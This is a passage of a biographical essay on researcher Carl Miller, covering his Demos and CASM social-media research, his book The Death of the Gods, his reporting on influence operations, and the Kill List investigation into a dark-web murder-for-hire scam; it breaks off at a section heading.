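# Carl Miller: researcher, writer and broadcaster on digital power

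## Education, Demos and the founding of CASM, 2008–2014

Carl Miller is a British researcher, author and broadcaster who studies how digital technology changes who holds power. He co-founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) at Demos, a London think tank, and has since investigated extremists, cybercriminals and influence operations. People in government, policing and the press read his work, partly because he combines analysis of very large sets of online posts with his own reporting.

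Miller read history at the University of Cambridge, graduating in 2008, and took a master's degree in war studies at King's College London the following year. He then went to Demos, a charity founded in 1993 by Geoff Mulgan and Martin Jacques, a former editor of *Marxism Today*. Demos describes itself as independent of any party. It was close to Tony Blair's Labour Party in the 1990s, and in 2010 the Conservative leader David Cameron launched one of its inquiries. It had 17 full-time staff in September 2008.

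It is uncertain exactly when Miller joined Demos. His name was on one of its reports by August 2010, so he was working with the think tank within about a year of his master's degree. In April 2012, Demos still described him as an Associate, while his regular co-author, Jamie Bartlett, was head of its Violence and Extremism Programme (Demos, 2012).

### Three studies with Jamie Bartlett

*The Power of Unreason* (2010) examined what conspiracy theories do for extremist groups. Bartlett and Miller studied the propaganda and ideology of more than 50 religious, far-right, far-left, environmental, anarchist and cult-based groups. They frequently found conspiracy theories at the centre of this material, as Miller wrote in *Conspiracy theories are an issue progressives can no longer ignore* (2010), a post on a left-leaning political blog. Such theories give a group an enemy, discredit moderate voices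 inside it and make violence look necessary. Bartlett and Miller wanted schools to teach critical thinking and the security services to be more open about counter-terrorism, arguing that official silence feeds suspicion.

The press notice for the report, Demos' *Silence from secret services could aid extremism* (2010), went further and gave conspiracy theories an important role in "tipping people into extremism". The report's design does not support that claim. A sample of extremist groups can show that extremists are fond of conspiracy theories, but testing whether the theories made them extreme would also require studying the many believers who are peaceful. Some of those believers took the report badly. In HuffPost's *The Dangers of Conspiracy Theories*, one of the report's authors recalled that a campaign to discredit it began within hours, and that bloggers portrayed its advice on critical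 thinking as a plan to push propaganda on children.

In 2012, Bartlett and Miller published "The Edge of Violence" in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*. The article grew out of a Demos project on al-Qaeda-inspired terrorism, and its main feature was a comparison group. The researchers worked in the UK, Canada, Denmark, France and the Netherlands, interviewing Islamist radicals as well as terrorists. Demos said that using non-terrorists as a control group set the project apart from earlier terrorism research. Miller did not write the 2010 Demos report of the same title, which MacArthur-Seal, in a review for the website openDemocracy, attributed to Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King.

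Bartlett and Miller treated violent and non-violent radicalisation as two processes with different end points. They argued that social and emotional forces often pushed people towards violence: an urge to act against injustice, the thrill of doing so, status within a group that had its own code of honour, and pressure from friends. If they were right, a government that treats every radical critic as a potential terrorist is watching the wrong people and may alienate some who could help it. However, the earlier report describes the boundary between the two groups as one that people can cross, according to Radicalisation Research's summary, *The edge of violence*. Someone in the non-violent group may therefore turn violent after the interview, which blurs the comparison the study depends on.

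In *Truth, Lies and the Internet* (2011), Bartlett and Miller turned from extremists to schoolchildren and examined whether young people could tell good information online from bad. Demos surveyed primary and secondary teachers in England and Wales online from 16 May to 16 July 2011 and received 509 responses. Demos described the survey as the largest of its kind to that date. The Nominet Trust, a charity, funded the research. The most widely reported findings, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor, were that one in four young people makes no checks on a new website and that fewer than one in ten ask who made it and why.

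Those two figures concern what pupils do, which a poll of teachers can capture only at second hand. The poll is better evidence of what teachers lacked. In *‘Truth, Lies & the Internet’*, an article for a Liberal Democrat website, Miller listed materials, training and, above all, time in a crowded curriculum. He and Bartlett proposed "digital fluency" as the remedy, meaning critical thinking, a working knowledge of how tools such as search engines work, and the habit of looking at more than one point of view. They developed the idea in a journal article the next year and, according to Radicalisation Research's *'Digital fluency'* (2015), conceded there that the poll had focused too narrowly on teachers.

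### When CASM began

Miller traces CASM to the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011. He said in an interview for The SI Lab's *Intelligence People* series that he and his colleagues were watching people argue over how much social media had mattered to the protests. By his account, they set up CASM when they concluded that social media would change both society and how researchers study it.

Published biographies give different years for CASM's founding. RUSI, the defence think tank where Miller sits on a taskforce, gives 2011 in its profile, *Carl Miller*. His publisher, Penguin, gives 2012 on its own *Carl Miller* page and lists him as Research Director from the start. Documents from the time point to 2012. When Demos announced a report by Miller and Bartlett on 27 April 2012, it gave neither of them a CASM title. By March 2013, Demos (2013) was issuing a "CASM policy paper" and naming Bartlett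 as the centre's Director. In December 2013, Wallner (2013) wrote in *The strengths and weaknesses of social media* that Bartlett had been running the centre for the last 18 months, which suggests he started in the middle of 2012.

Some accounts put the centre's launch in January 2012. That is possible, but Demos would then have left its new centre out of a press notice on exactly the centre's subject three months later. The plan most likely dates from 2011 and the working centre from the first half of 2012. Miller's own title may have come later still, since *‘Digital fluency’* (Miller and Bartlett, 2012), the journal article on their schools research, lists him as an Associate that December.

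CASM was from early on a joint venture between Demos and the Text Analytics Group at the University of Sussex, a group of computer scientists who write software for processing language. Demos supplied the policy questions, and the Sussex group provided the means of answering them.

### #Intelligence and the word SOCMINT

In April 2012 Demos announced *#Intelligence*, a report that Bartlett and Miller wrote with Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Rioters had used social media and phone messaging to organise in English cities the previous August, and the London Olympics were three months away. Bartlett, Miller and Omand argued that information from social media, which they named social media intelligence or SOCMINT, could help the police identify crimes, give them early warning of disorder, inform them about particular groups and people, and show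 officials what was worrying the public.

Their difficulty was that the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), which governed surveillance in Britain, predated Facebook and Twitter. In his 2012 Prospect essay *Surveillance needs a status update*, Miller explained that RIPA rests on a spatial idea of privacy, in which recording a conversation in somebody's home is more intrusive than recording the same conversation in the street. A post that 400 acquaintances can read fits neither case. US courts were struggling with the same problem in 2010, when a Californian court excused a defendant from handing over "private" Facebook and Myspace messages and a New York court decided the opposite.

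The authors' answer was to divide the field in two. The state could do open-source work, such as gauging tension in a community from public tweets, on much the same footing as a university or a company, provided that it did not identify individuals. Intrusive work had to pass six tests:

- a sufficient and lasting cause
- honest motives
- methods that are necessary and in proportion to the harm
- proper authority, with oversight from outside
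- secret methods only where open sources will not do
- a reasonable prospect of success

The list follows the traditional conditions for a just war almost item by item, with surveillance in place of force. The third test covers necessity and proportionality, while legitimacy rests mostly on the second and fourth. The tests are sensible but general, so their effect depends almost entirely on who applies them. #Intelligence therefore called for a review of RIPA across departments, a public consultation on how the government meant to use SOCMINT, and a single centre of expertise for the whole of government.

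*#Intelligence* came out as the government was preparing the Draft Communications Data Bill, which would have widened official access to records of who contacted whom online. The campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch and the Conservative MP David Davis condemned the bill as illiberal, intrusive and indiscriminate. Their most specific complaint was that nobody can obtain a warrant in advance for surveillance in real time. Miller replied in Prospect that even bodies as unlikely as the Environment Agency could already collect such records with only their own senior staff's approval, so the bill probably set no precedent. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a critic could accept all of it and conclude that the existing safeguards were too loose as well.

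These objections were to the bill, and only some of them apply to *#Intelligence*. Miller's *Social media, national security and privacy* (2012) acknowledges one that does: some people oppose on principle any "colonisation and taming" of online spaces by the state. The six conditions in *#Intelligence* cannot satisfy them, because they object to the state doing this at all, however properly it is done.

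A second problem is the unclear distinction between open and intrusive work. In its summary of the report, Demos counted the collection of public data about a specific person as intrusive. Miller, writing in Prospect, counted work as intrusive when the state breaks through somebody's privacy settings. Under his version, an officer could compile a file on one person's public tweets without passing any of the six tests. Bartlett and Miller evidently saw that two categories were too few, because their 2013 paper on policing, written with Jeremy Crump and Lynne Middleton, had four: open SOCMINT, directed covert surveillance, covert human sources, and interception. Infosecurity Magazine (*UK think-tank advocates a central hub for police social media intelligence*) reported that the open category now covered only data in which the user has no expectation of privacy.

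The *Information Warfare* page of Carl Miller's website describes *#Intelligence* as the paper that coined the word "SOCMINT". Later writing on British surveillance law also dates the term to 2012 and credits the same three men, citing their article in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. That is good support, but the credit traces back to their own work and doesn't rule out earlier use. The claim covers only the word. Omand told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that marketing firms, police forces and health departments were already doing this kind of analysis.

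### How CASM read tweets

Demos had long looked for unusual ways to hear from the public. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Centre for the Analysis of Social Media*, Miller wrote that Demos researchers had gone to hairdressers and built an urban beach. He wanted CASM to add a new discipline, "social media science". The volume of posts made this difficult. Nobody can read a million tweets, and counting keywords is misleading because the same word can be an insult, a joke or a quotation.

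CASM's solution was to have people teach software the distinction they cared about. *Language technology for agile social media science* (Wibberley, Reffin and Weir, 2013) describes the Sussex group's tool, which extended an existing program named DUALIST. The centre's later software, Method52, served the same purpose. The work has four steps.

1. **Collection.** The researchers choose keywords and gather every available post that contains them.
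2. **Labelling.** Analysts read a sample and sort it by hand, for instance into "relevant" and "irrelevant". They set part of the sample aside as a "gold standard" for later testing.
3. **Training.** The software learns which words are commoner in each pile and uses them to sort new posts. DUALIST speeds this up by asking the analyst about the posts it finds hardest to place.
4. **Testing.** The researchers run the trained classifier on the gold-standard posts and count its disagreements with the human labels.

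Researchers can also arrange classifiers in a cascade, so that the first discards irrelevant posts and the second sorts the rest by attitude. But errors build up from one stage to the next. If each of two stages keeps 80% of the posts it should, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 64% of those posts get through both.

*Anti-Social Media*, a study of racial slurs on Twitter that Demos published in February 2014, is a useful example for explaining what the test measures. Bartlett wrote it with Jeremy Reffin of the Sussex group; Miller was not an author. In a hypothetical study of this kind, with invented numbers, a team collects 100,000 tweets containing a slur, and analysts label a random 500 for testing. They judge 50 of the 500 hateful. The classifier flags 60, including 35 of the analysts' 50.

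Its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 35 out of 60, or 58%. Its recall, the share of hateful tweets that it catches, is 35 out of 50, or 70%. It makes 40 mistakes (25 false alarms and 15 misses), so its overall accuracy is 92%, but a program that declared every tweet harmless would score 90%. Precision and recall are therefore more useful measures for a rare category. They can also be used to correct the classifier's count across the whole collection, where it would flag about 12,000 tweets when the true number is nearer 10,000.

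No such correction can fix the human labels, because when two careful readers disagree about a joke, the software has no correct label to learn from. Bartlett concluded from the real study that most of the slurs were not obviously used in a prejudicial or hateful way, and that it is very hard to know what somebody means from one tweet.

Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, however well a classifier is tested, and this mattered more as CASM's ambitions grew. In August 2014 Bartlett, Miller and three Sussex colleagues published *Vox Digitas*, on whether European leaders could listen to citizens through Twitter. Their starting point, according to Experientia's *How EU leaders can listen to the views of their citizens*, was that close to 350 million people in Europe were using social networks. Only some of them used Twitter, and fewer still used it to talk about the European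 Union. Miller was attracted by the speed of the data. He told The SI Lab that social scientists had usually studied events after they were over, whereas data in near real time allowed them to intervene in what they were researching.

Clients would also pay for that speed. In 2014 Miller co-founded CASM Technology, a company that shares the Demos centre's name but is separate from the think tank. RUSI lists him as a partner. The centre is a research unit inside a charity and publishes policy reports, while the company builds tools for analysing online text and does commissioned research. Miller kept his post at Demos, so from 2014 he had a business interest in the kind of analysis he was recommending to governments.

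## The Death of the Gods, reporting and research on influence operations, 2015–2022

By 2015 Miller was writing about political power as well as social media data. That year he and Raphel Hogarth asked in Demos's quarterly magazine whether Britain had just held its first social media election. He then began travelling to meet people who had gained or lost power through digital technology. In *We Might Not Get To Choose Which Future We Live In* (2017), he told his speaking agency, Speakers Corner, that he had met hackers in Las Vegas and techno-activists in Berlin, lived in a political-technology commune in East London, and built a bot to speak for him on Twitter. The resulting book, *The Death of the Gods*, came out on 23 August 2018.

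### What Miller means by power

Miller defines power as the ability to shape the world and therefore people's lives. On the Carnegie Council podcast *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (2023), he said it includes force, money and persuasion. He thinks the idea is most useful in times of upheaval, such as the Industrial Revolution, when people argued over who owned the means of production.

Miller argues in the book that power is passing to those who own or understand digital technology. His second claim, which he treats as more serious, is that the old restraints on power have stopped working. He compares laws, professional codes and social norms to the bars of a cage, and thinks power has changed shape and slipped between them.

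Miller finds examples in most areas of public life. Technology companies give away services in return for personal data, and so escape many laws written to protect paying customers, according to a review on the blog Oikofuge. Political campaigns can do things online that election rules forbid offline. Armies have rules of engagement for physical combat but none for fighting over information.

Miller's boldest example is hackers, whom he calls "a strange new kind of ruling class", a phrase quoted in Blazej Kaucz's review for the criminology site CrimeTalk. At DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas, Miller watched people break into laptops using light and sound, and show that they could make wind turbines catch fire. Hackers can see how devices work, which most people cannot, and can therefore change what the devices do. But a ruling class normally has some common interest and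 some means of governing, whereas hackers share only a skill. By Miller's own description, they include Nazis and hippies and fight on both sides of every major conflict.

### A clickbait publisher in Kosovo

In June 2017, Miller went to Pristina to interview a 24-year-old computer science graduate whom he calls Burim, a pseudonym. Miller (2018) told the story in UnHerd, a British opinion website, on the day the book appeared. The Government of Canada's *Fake for profit* contains a longer account of what is evidently the same interview.

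Burim owned about a dozen Facebook pages that together could reach close to a million people, and he had bought most of them. He paid 2,000 euros for an evangelical Christian page with 100,000 likes. Building a page of about that size through Facebook advertising had cost him 20,000 euros. He tested each new page by posting a few stories and counting clicks for three or four hours, and he resold it if the results were poor. He wanted readers who were "digitally illiterate", preferably American and at least 30 years old.

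Seven employees supplied the pages with stories they copied from similar operations, and gory stories did best. The stories linked to Burim's websites, where Google's advertising service paid him for clicks on adverts. Such services let advertisers reach a particular kind of reader on whatever site they visit, so a site with no reputation can compete with a newspaper for the same money. Burim was earning between 400 and a few thousand euros a day, although that figure rests on an interview with one anonymous man.

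Miller argues that Burim did well because he ignored the rules of journalism. Checking facts costs money, and a reporter who does it competes for clicks with someone who copies stories without reading them. Meanwhile, the number of journalists in Britain had fallen by up to a third as advertising revenue shrank.

The case is weaker evidence that power had passed to people like Burim, because Facebook and Google set the terms of his trade and had far more power than he did. He depended on Facebook for his readers and on Google for most of his income. Facebook had already closed some of his pages, and he knew it was trying to put him out of business. At least 200 others in Kosovo, Macedonia and Albania were doing the same work, and clicks were getting harder to win.

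### Cybercrime and the police

The book also follows police officers on a cybercrime raid in British suburbia, which Miller described in the Sunday Times as well. His larger subject was how badly policing fits cybercrime, because a police force's authority stops at the border, while an attacker can be in one country and the victims in several others.

An attacker also doesn't need much skill. Miller found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on sale as a ready-made product with drop-down menus and a help button. An officer can visit only one suspect at a time, but the buyers may be anywhere, and raiding one of them does not stop the seller.

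In 2015 Theresa May, then home secretary, said that crime in England and Wales had fallen by 64% since 1995, but the official figures had for years left out computer misuse. The statistics first included it the following year, adding about 4 million cybercrimes to some 7 million conventional crimes, according to Oikofuge's summary of the book. The blog's author concludes that crime had simply moved online, but the figures cannot establish that because nobody had counted cybercrime in the same way in 1995. They also do not support the publisher's claim that "more crime now happens online than offline", since 4 million out of 11 million is a little over a third. They do support the narrower but still serious criticism that ministers were judging the police by a measure that left out millions of offences.

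### Digital democracy in Taiwan

Miller's main example of technology giving citizens more power was Taiwan. In March 2014 protesters occupied the country's parliament after the ruling party tried to force through a trade agreement with China. The next government asked a group of civic hackers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") for a better way to consult the public. Audrey Tang, a member of g0v, joined the cabinet in 2016 and became digital minister.

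The hackers' answer was vTaiwan, a process that combines online debate with in-person meetings. Miller, writing for UnHerd, followed its use in the dispute over Uber. The organisers first published a fact-checked timeline. Taxi drivers, passengers, officials and Uber's representatives then logged on to Polis, a platform where they wrote short statements beginning "My feeling is" and voted on each other's statements by choosing to agree, disagree or abstain.

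Polis records votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and places people who vote alike close together on a map. It then gives most prominence to statements with support in every group. Suppose 70 people are in one group and 30 in another. A statement that all 70 accept and all 30 reject has 70% support overall. A statement that 60% of each group accepts has less support overall but fits this criterion much better, because most people in both groups accept it. People who want others to see their statements therefore have a reason to write something the other side can accept.

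Participants in the Uber debate first split into a group that wanted a ban and a group that preferred using Uber. By the fourth week, 95% of participants agreed that the government should press the taxi industry to raise its service to Uber's standard. In May 2016 the government promised to ratify all the points of agreement. App-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut metered fares, and taxis no longer had to be yellow.

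This was a real change in the rules, but the 95% figure doesn't show that participants agreed about a ban, since almost anyone can support better taxis. They found common ground on a related issue and left officials to settle the rest. The process also reflected only the views of those who took part, and Miller acknowledged that poor and vulnerable people are the least likely to do so online.

Taiwan's premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process. By Miller's 2018 count, only 19 topics had done so, most of them about digital regulation, and 16 had led to decisive government action. In *Taiwan Is Crowdsourcing an Everybody-Wins Democracy* (2020), Miller credited the process with the core of about a dozen laws and regulations. He said its biggest difficulty was that it matters only if it is connected to real decisions. In Taiwan the government started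 each process, so elected politicians still chose the questions.

### Are people freer or more controlled?

Miller told the Carnegie Council that power is concentrating and spreading out at the same time. Silicon Valley companies dominate their markets, but Eliot Higgins, who once argued in the comments on the Guardian's website, founded the investigative group Bellingcat. He used social media posts to track the missile launcher involved in shooting down flight MH17. In Nominet's profile *Analysing the digital power struggle*, Miller said he had expected to find a world of authoritarian control and was surprised to find "as many liberations as I did the opposite". He called technology "a grand net positive".

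Counting liberations does not settle the matter, because they differ so much in size. Bellingcat is a remarkable organisation, but Facebook decides what billions of people see. The book is more persuasive on whether the old rules still work, which its cases can answer. Miller's proposals include a Royal Society of Technologists, digital citizenship lessons in schools and ethical standards built into platforms. These are modest next to the problem he describes, and he admitted that the hard part was acting quickly enough.

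### Reviews and the Transmission Prize

*Treating reality like a playground*, by the sociologist David Beer in the Catholic Herald, was the most searching review. Beer found the book highly readable and accepted that Miller was offering stories about power and had not set out to build a theory of it, but thought Miller lacked a clear sense of what power is and is not. Some of the stories seemed to him to be about scams, manipulation or influence. He also noticed that older forms of power, such as ideology, almost disappear from the account. The publisher's page for the book quotes Beer's praise but leaves out these objections.

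Beer's criticism is fair. Miller's definition is so wide that it covers Burim, Google and the British Army, and it gives a reader no way to compare them. A theory would have to explain, for instance, why Google can ruin Burim but not the reverse.

Bryan Appleyard in the Sunday Times called the book "a series of horror stories" that would confirm readers' worst fears about the internet. He thought Miller was most effective on Russian propaganda, which tries to destroy belief in general rather than win belief for itself. Kaucz, by contrast, considered the chapter on warfare the clearest example of the book's main weakness, its scattered arguments, because it moves between armies, attention-seeking and fact-checking. Joe Fay's review in The Register also stressed the alarming side, with a headline telling readers who were not yet scared of technology that they had not been paying attention.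 Wendy Grossman reviewed the book for ZDNet.

In 2019 Miller shared the Transmission Prize with Jamie Bartlett, his co-founder at CASM. Bartlett and Sir David Omand, who wrote *#Intelligence* with Miller, had both supplied quotations praising *The Death of the Gods*, so the independent reviews are a better guide to its reception than the publisher's endorsements.

### The 77th Brigade, BBC Click and UnHerd

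In 2018 Wired published Miller's *Inside the British Army's secret information warfare machine*, a report on the 77th Brigade, a unit in Berkshire that works in information and psychological warfare. Miller met some of its soldiers for *The Death of the Gods*. A reporter with this kind of access sees what the army is willing to show, and cannot learn from it how the unit's messages affect people.

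He also wrote about Kosovo's clickbait trade for BBC News and presented reports for the BBC's technology programme Click. His Click report on Taiwan was the basis of a 2019 article about vTaiwan's work on Uber and electric vehicles, reposted the same year as *We dream of a consensus-based politics*. UnHerd's author page lists 12 columns he wrote between August 2018 and May 2019, covering online crime, privacy and the public backlash against technology companies. He returned to the site in 2025.

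### Suspicious edits on Wikipedia

In 2018 Miller asked in the New Statesman whether Wikipedia could survive a determined attack. Anyone can edit the encyclopedia, and volunteers remove bad changes. They can easily spot vandalism, but a patient editor who follows the rules and shifts the wording a little at a time is much harder to catch.

He investigated the question for the BBC by looking at Wikipedia edits about China and Taiwan. His website lists the BBC article as *China and Taiwan Clash over Wikipedia edits* and the BBC Click report as *Wikipedia Infiltrated by Pro-Chinese Editors*. "Infiltrated" suggests that somebody organised the editors, which "Clash" does not, though neither title names the Chinese government as the culprit.

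Infiltration is much harder to prove, because a patriotic student and a paid official could make the same change and the public edit history would not show which of them had made it.

Miller's research on the problem also includes *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, which examines edits about the war in Ukraine, and *Identifying Sock-puppets on Wikipedia*. Sock-puppets are accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people. The second paper used semantic clustering, which groups texts that are close in meaning.

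Investigators can use clustering to find accounts that may deserve a closer look, but they need other evidence to identify the accounts' owner or link that owner to a government.

In another project, Miller analysed more than 100,000 messages from Chinese diplomatic accounts, according to the security research centre CREST. There was no doubt about who was responsible for the messages because the government was posting under its own name, but he could learn little from them about concealed activity.

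### Pro-Russian hashtags and the "information war"

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CASM analysed accounts pushing pro-Russian messages, including the hashtag #IStandWithPutin. Some of the accounts were from India, South Africa and elsewhere in the Global South.

Carl Miller's website lists the analysis as *Possible Russian Information Operations during the Invasion of Ukraine*. The title does not attribute the activity to the Russian state, and this caution is justified because accounts that write alike may have one operator or may belong to people who share a language and a political outlook. Genuine users also join in once a hashtag is popular, so a campaign that began with paid accounts soon contains real supporters.

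That April, Miller concluded in The Atlantic that Ukraine seemed to be winning the information war only to people who left out the Global South. His website lists the article as *Stop Saying Ukraine is winning the information war*. The pro-Russian messages appealed to audiences there, presenting Russia as a friend of India or of African liberation movements and accusing the West of hypocrisy and NATO of aggression. *Miller on #IStandWithPutin* (2022), a post on a University of Vermont blog, quotes his view that many countries are deeply hostile to the West and that "sympathy for Russia is real".

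Western feeds are a poor guide to world opinion, but if sympathy for Russia was already real, the hashtags may only have expressed it. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that researchers have reached no consensus on whether foreign propaganda works, and warns governments against using it as a scapegoat for problems at home. CASM's data measured who was posting. To show that Russia was winning anything, Miller would have needed evidence that the posts changed what people believed or what governments did.

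Ukraine urgently needed weapons and money, and most of these could come only from Western countries. It could lose the argument in Delhi and still win the support its survival most depended on. Miller's case is therefore strongest over the longer term, when sanctions and diplomatic isolation would need support from more of the world.

### The case against focusing on "disinformation"

In World Politics Review, Miller argued that a focus on "disinformation" causes more problems than it solves. His own cases support this. Burim did not care whether his stories were true, and many were merely lurid. Much of the pro-Russian material in 2022 consisted of opinions about colonialism and NATO, which fact-checkers could not mark false. A government that looks only for falsehoods will miss much of this activity, and if it widens the search it will soon be judging the opinions of ordinary citizens.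 The alternative is to act against the people, money and infrastructure behind an operation, an approach Miller later developed into his D-RAIL framework.

Alicia Wanless, who also studies influence campaigns, reached a similar position. In *There Is No Getting Ahead of Disinformation Without Moving Past It* (2023), she accepts that disinformation is real and harmful, but argues that the public focus on it makes democracies miss larger problems.

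Kelley (2024), in *Understanding Russian Disinformation and How the Joint Force Can Address It*, takes the opposite view. He argues that disinformation is central to Russian strategy and that Russia will dominate information warfare if the United States fails to treat it that way. He thinks American defence leaders know about the problem but have neither assessed its impact nor done enough to counter it. The disagreement is partly about words, since Miller also wants governments to act against Russian operations.

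Miller's approach suits organised and concealed campaigns, but it is harder to apply to false information with no operation behind it. If thousands of people sincerely share a dangerous medical rumour, there may be no paymaster to sanction and no network to dismantle, but health officials still have to find the false claim and answer it. Governments would need a different approach to such rumours, one that considers whether the content is true.

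## The Kill List investigation and podcast, 2020–2025

Just before Christmas 2016, while researching *The Death of the Gods*, Miller met Chris Monteiro in a pub. Monteiro was a London IT worker whose hobby was exposing frauds on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with software that hides their identity and location. He told Miller that he had been reading private messages on Besa Mafia, a website offering murder for hire.

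Monteiro told the podcast Darknet Diaries that getting in had taken very little skill. He opened an account as "Boaty McBoatface" and ordered the murder of Bob the Builder, a children's television character. The web address of his order ended in a number, and when he changed the number he saw another customer's message. He then wrote a script to save every message on the site. Some were jokes, but others gave a real person's name, address and daily movements, and he could match some of these to Bitcoin payments.

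Miller concluded that he could not write about the messages until the police had investigated. He knew cybercrime officers from his earlier reporting, so he arranged for Monteiro to meet the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime in Britain. Monteiro gave the agency a prioritised list of cases. NCA officers later broke down Monteiro's door and arrested him on suspicion of running the site. Its administrator, who called himself Yura, resented Monteiro's blog posts about the fraud and had put Monteiro's name in the site's metadata. The officers let Monteiro go, and he gave up the subject for a time.

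Monteiro and Miller had planned a short podcast looking back at the site, which they expected to take about eight weeks. Then, in 2020, Monteiro got into the page Yura used to manage the business, and the team began to receive new orders almost as soon as customers sent them. Some press accounts date his original discovery to that year, but he had already found a less effective way in.

### A fraud with dangerous customers

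Yura had no killers to send. When customers asked whether the site could arrange a murder in a particular place, Yura always said yes. They then sent the target's details and agreed a price, usually $5,000 or $10,000. Yura told them to pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is done. Escrow protects buyers from dishonest sellers on real dark web drug markets, but it didn't protect Yura's customers because Yura also ran the supposedly independent escrow services.

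After a customer had paid, Miller told Fox News, Yura would claim that the hitman had got lost or mislaid his gun, or that the target was too well protected. Yura would then ask for more money to send somebody better, and eventually stop replying. In March 2021 the New York Times reported that no known murder had been attributed to any site of this kind, according to *GPS trackers, an underground holding tank, a Mexican vacation*, a report in Spokane's Inlander.

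However, at least one customer went on to kill. In 2016 Stephen Allwine, a church deacon in Minnesota, paid Besa Mafia to murder his wife, Amy. FBI agents visited the couple to warn her, not knowing that he was the customer. Allwine later drugged and shot her himself and made the death look like suicide. Miller said that the local officer who came to the house knew nothing about the order and almost closed the scene. A court convicted Allwine of first-degree murder, and he is serving life without parole.

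One murder cannot show how often disappointed customers turn to violence. Monteiro thinks dozens of people on the list have probably died and that he could have saved half of them, but he gave no evidence for either figure. He described a man who died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound two weeks after somebody paid $5,000 to have him killed, but could not say whether there had been foul play. The list eventually grew to more than 900 people, and over several years some of them would have died of ordinary causes.

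### Whether to warn the targets

The team took the first live orders to the Metropolitan Police, who checked Miller's mental health before taking him seriously. None of the orders concerned anyone in Britain, so the officers passed them to Interpol to forward to police forces abroad.

Miller thought this was too risky. He expected Interpol to remove the team's names, leaving a detective in Italy or Switzerland with an unexplained document and nobody to ask about it. The team would also be unable to send that detective updates, although customers were still adding money and suggesting dates. He also feared that another police force would give a warning as careless as the one Amy Allwine had received.

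Contacting the targets directly was risky because the customer might live with the target and answer the phone, or might learn of the warning, panic and attack. Miller still called between one and two dozen people in little more than a week. Almost all the calls failed, mostly because people didn't pick up or took him for a scammer. The team then sent local journalists to find the targets in person, and people began to believe them.

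Even a successful warning could harm the target. Miller said that one man in Wisconsin took the news calmly, but a week later he was getting out of his car ready to fight and running indoors when traffic passed. The team warned people despite this risk because a target who knew about an order could take precautions and give the police information about likely suspects.

The team also had to choose whom to warn first. About 500 names were on the list at that stage, according to Ribchester's *Journalist Carl Miller on his podcast Kill List*, and the team gave priority to the 175 for whom customers had made down payments. Payment is a sensible way to separate serious customers from jokers, but it can miss somebody who distrusts the website and plans to do the killing himself. The size of a payment is a poor guide to how serious a customer is. The smallest order Miller saw, for about £100, came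 from a shop worker in Britain who tried to have a colleague killed over an affair with their manager.

Police in several countries distrusted the team. Officers in Spain laughed at them, and an American officer told one target that the journalists were probably the scammers. Swiss police suspected them of running the site to create a story. The suspicions were wrong but not absurd, since the team knew the details of secret murder plots, had obtained them by hacking and was making a podcast. Miller said that police investigations became more effective once the FBI had verified the information and begun working on the American cases. The FBI eventually took over the list, to his great relief.

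### The case of Ronald Ilg

In February 2021 Ronald Ilg, a Spokane doctor who treated newborns, used the site to order an assault on a former colleague. He then ordered the kidnapping of his estranged wife, to force her to drop their divorce and return to him. Neither order was for a murder. He sent more than $60,000 in Bitcoin, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Spokane Doctor Sentenced to Eight Years in Federal Prison* (2023).

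Ilg's wife told a court that the BBC contacted her on 2 April and explained that the people he had reached were scammers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane doctor accused of attempted kidnapping appears in federal court*. Inlander reported that the journalists worked for the BBC with help from an unnamed source. Neither newspaper named Miller or Monteiro, but both men describe the case as theirs, and the details fit.

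The journalists also gave the FBI screenshots and payment information. Bitcoin payments leave a public record that identifies accounts by codes, not by their owners' names. Investigators traced the payments to an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which held Ilg's name and Social Security number. Federal agents met him at the airport when he returned from Mexico on 11 April. At his house, they found a note with his username and password for the site in a safe that opened with his fingerprint.

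The legal news site Law & Crime credits Ilg's girlfriend with alerting his wife, but this is probably wrong, because the girlfriend's message was dated 8 April, six days after the BBC's call. The same report notes that, according to the criminal complaint, journalists first told the FBI.

Ilg's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the dark web messages from the trial, but he refused. Weeks later Ilg pleaded guilty to transmitting threats in interstate commerce. In January 2023 the judge sentenced him to 96 months in prison, the most that the plea agreement allowed, and fined him $100,000. The hitmen were imaginary, but this did not help him, since the judge stressed how much Ilg had paid to make sure they would act. A defendant in Spain who argued that the site was fake also went to prison.

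### Arrests, convictions and lives at risk

The team's published totals differ slightly. Around the podcast's release, Fox News, citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported 175 orders passed to police, 32 convictions and more than 150 years of prison sentences. In *Kill List*, a talk at the DEF CON hackers' conference, Miller and Monteiro (2025) reported more than 175 orders, 34 arrests, 28 convictions and over 180 years of sentences.

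The number of convictions would not normally fall while the sentences grew, so the earlier figure may have included people not yet convicted. The 2025 figures are more useful because they separate arrests from convictions, but they are still the investigators' own count. Court records support individual cases but not the total. It is also unclear which cases belong in the total. Kristy Felkins of Nevada received five years in prison for an order she placed with Besa Mafia in 2016, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman*, but that was four years before the live orders began.

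The 28 convictions amount to 16% of the 175 orders, but this rate does not measure how many targets were in danger. Police may fail to identify a customer, decline to investigate or lack the evidence for a trial, none of which makes the target safer. Some cases were also still in court. But a customer can also be guilty of soliciting murder without having the nerve to commit one. The 175 orders also exclude people whose enemies had not paid.

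For the same reasons, nobody can say how many lives the investigation saved. Podcast Review's *Kill List Tells a Gripping Story In Spite of Itself* credits it with preventing "numerous murders". That is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing what each customer would have done without the warning or arrest.

Romanian police made a series of arrests of people connected with the site, which closed for a while and then returned. Monteiro lost his access in 2023. He has since seen customers arrested in the United States, Switzerland and Austria, and infers that a law enforcement agency now has its own source of information.

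### Violence against women

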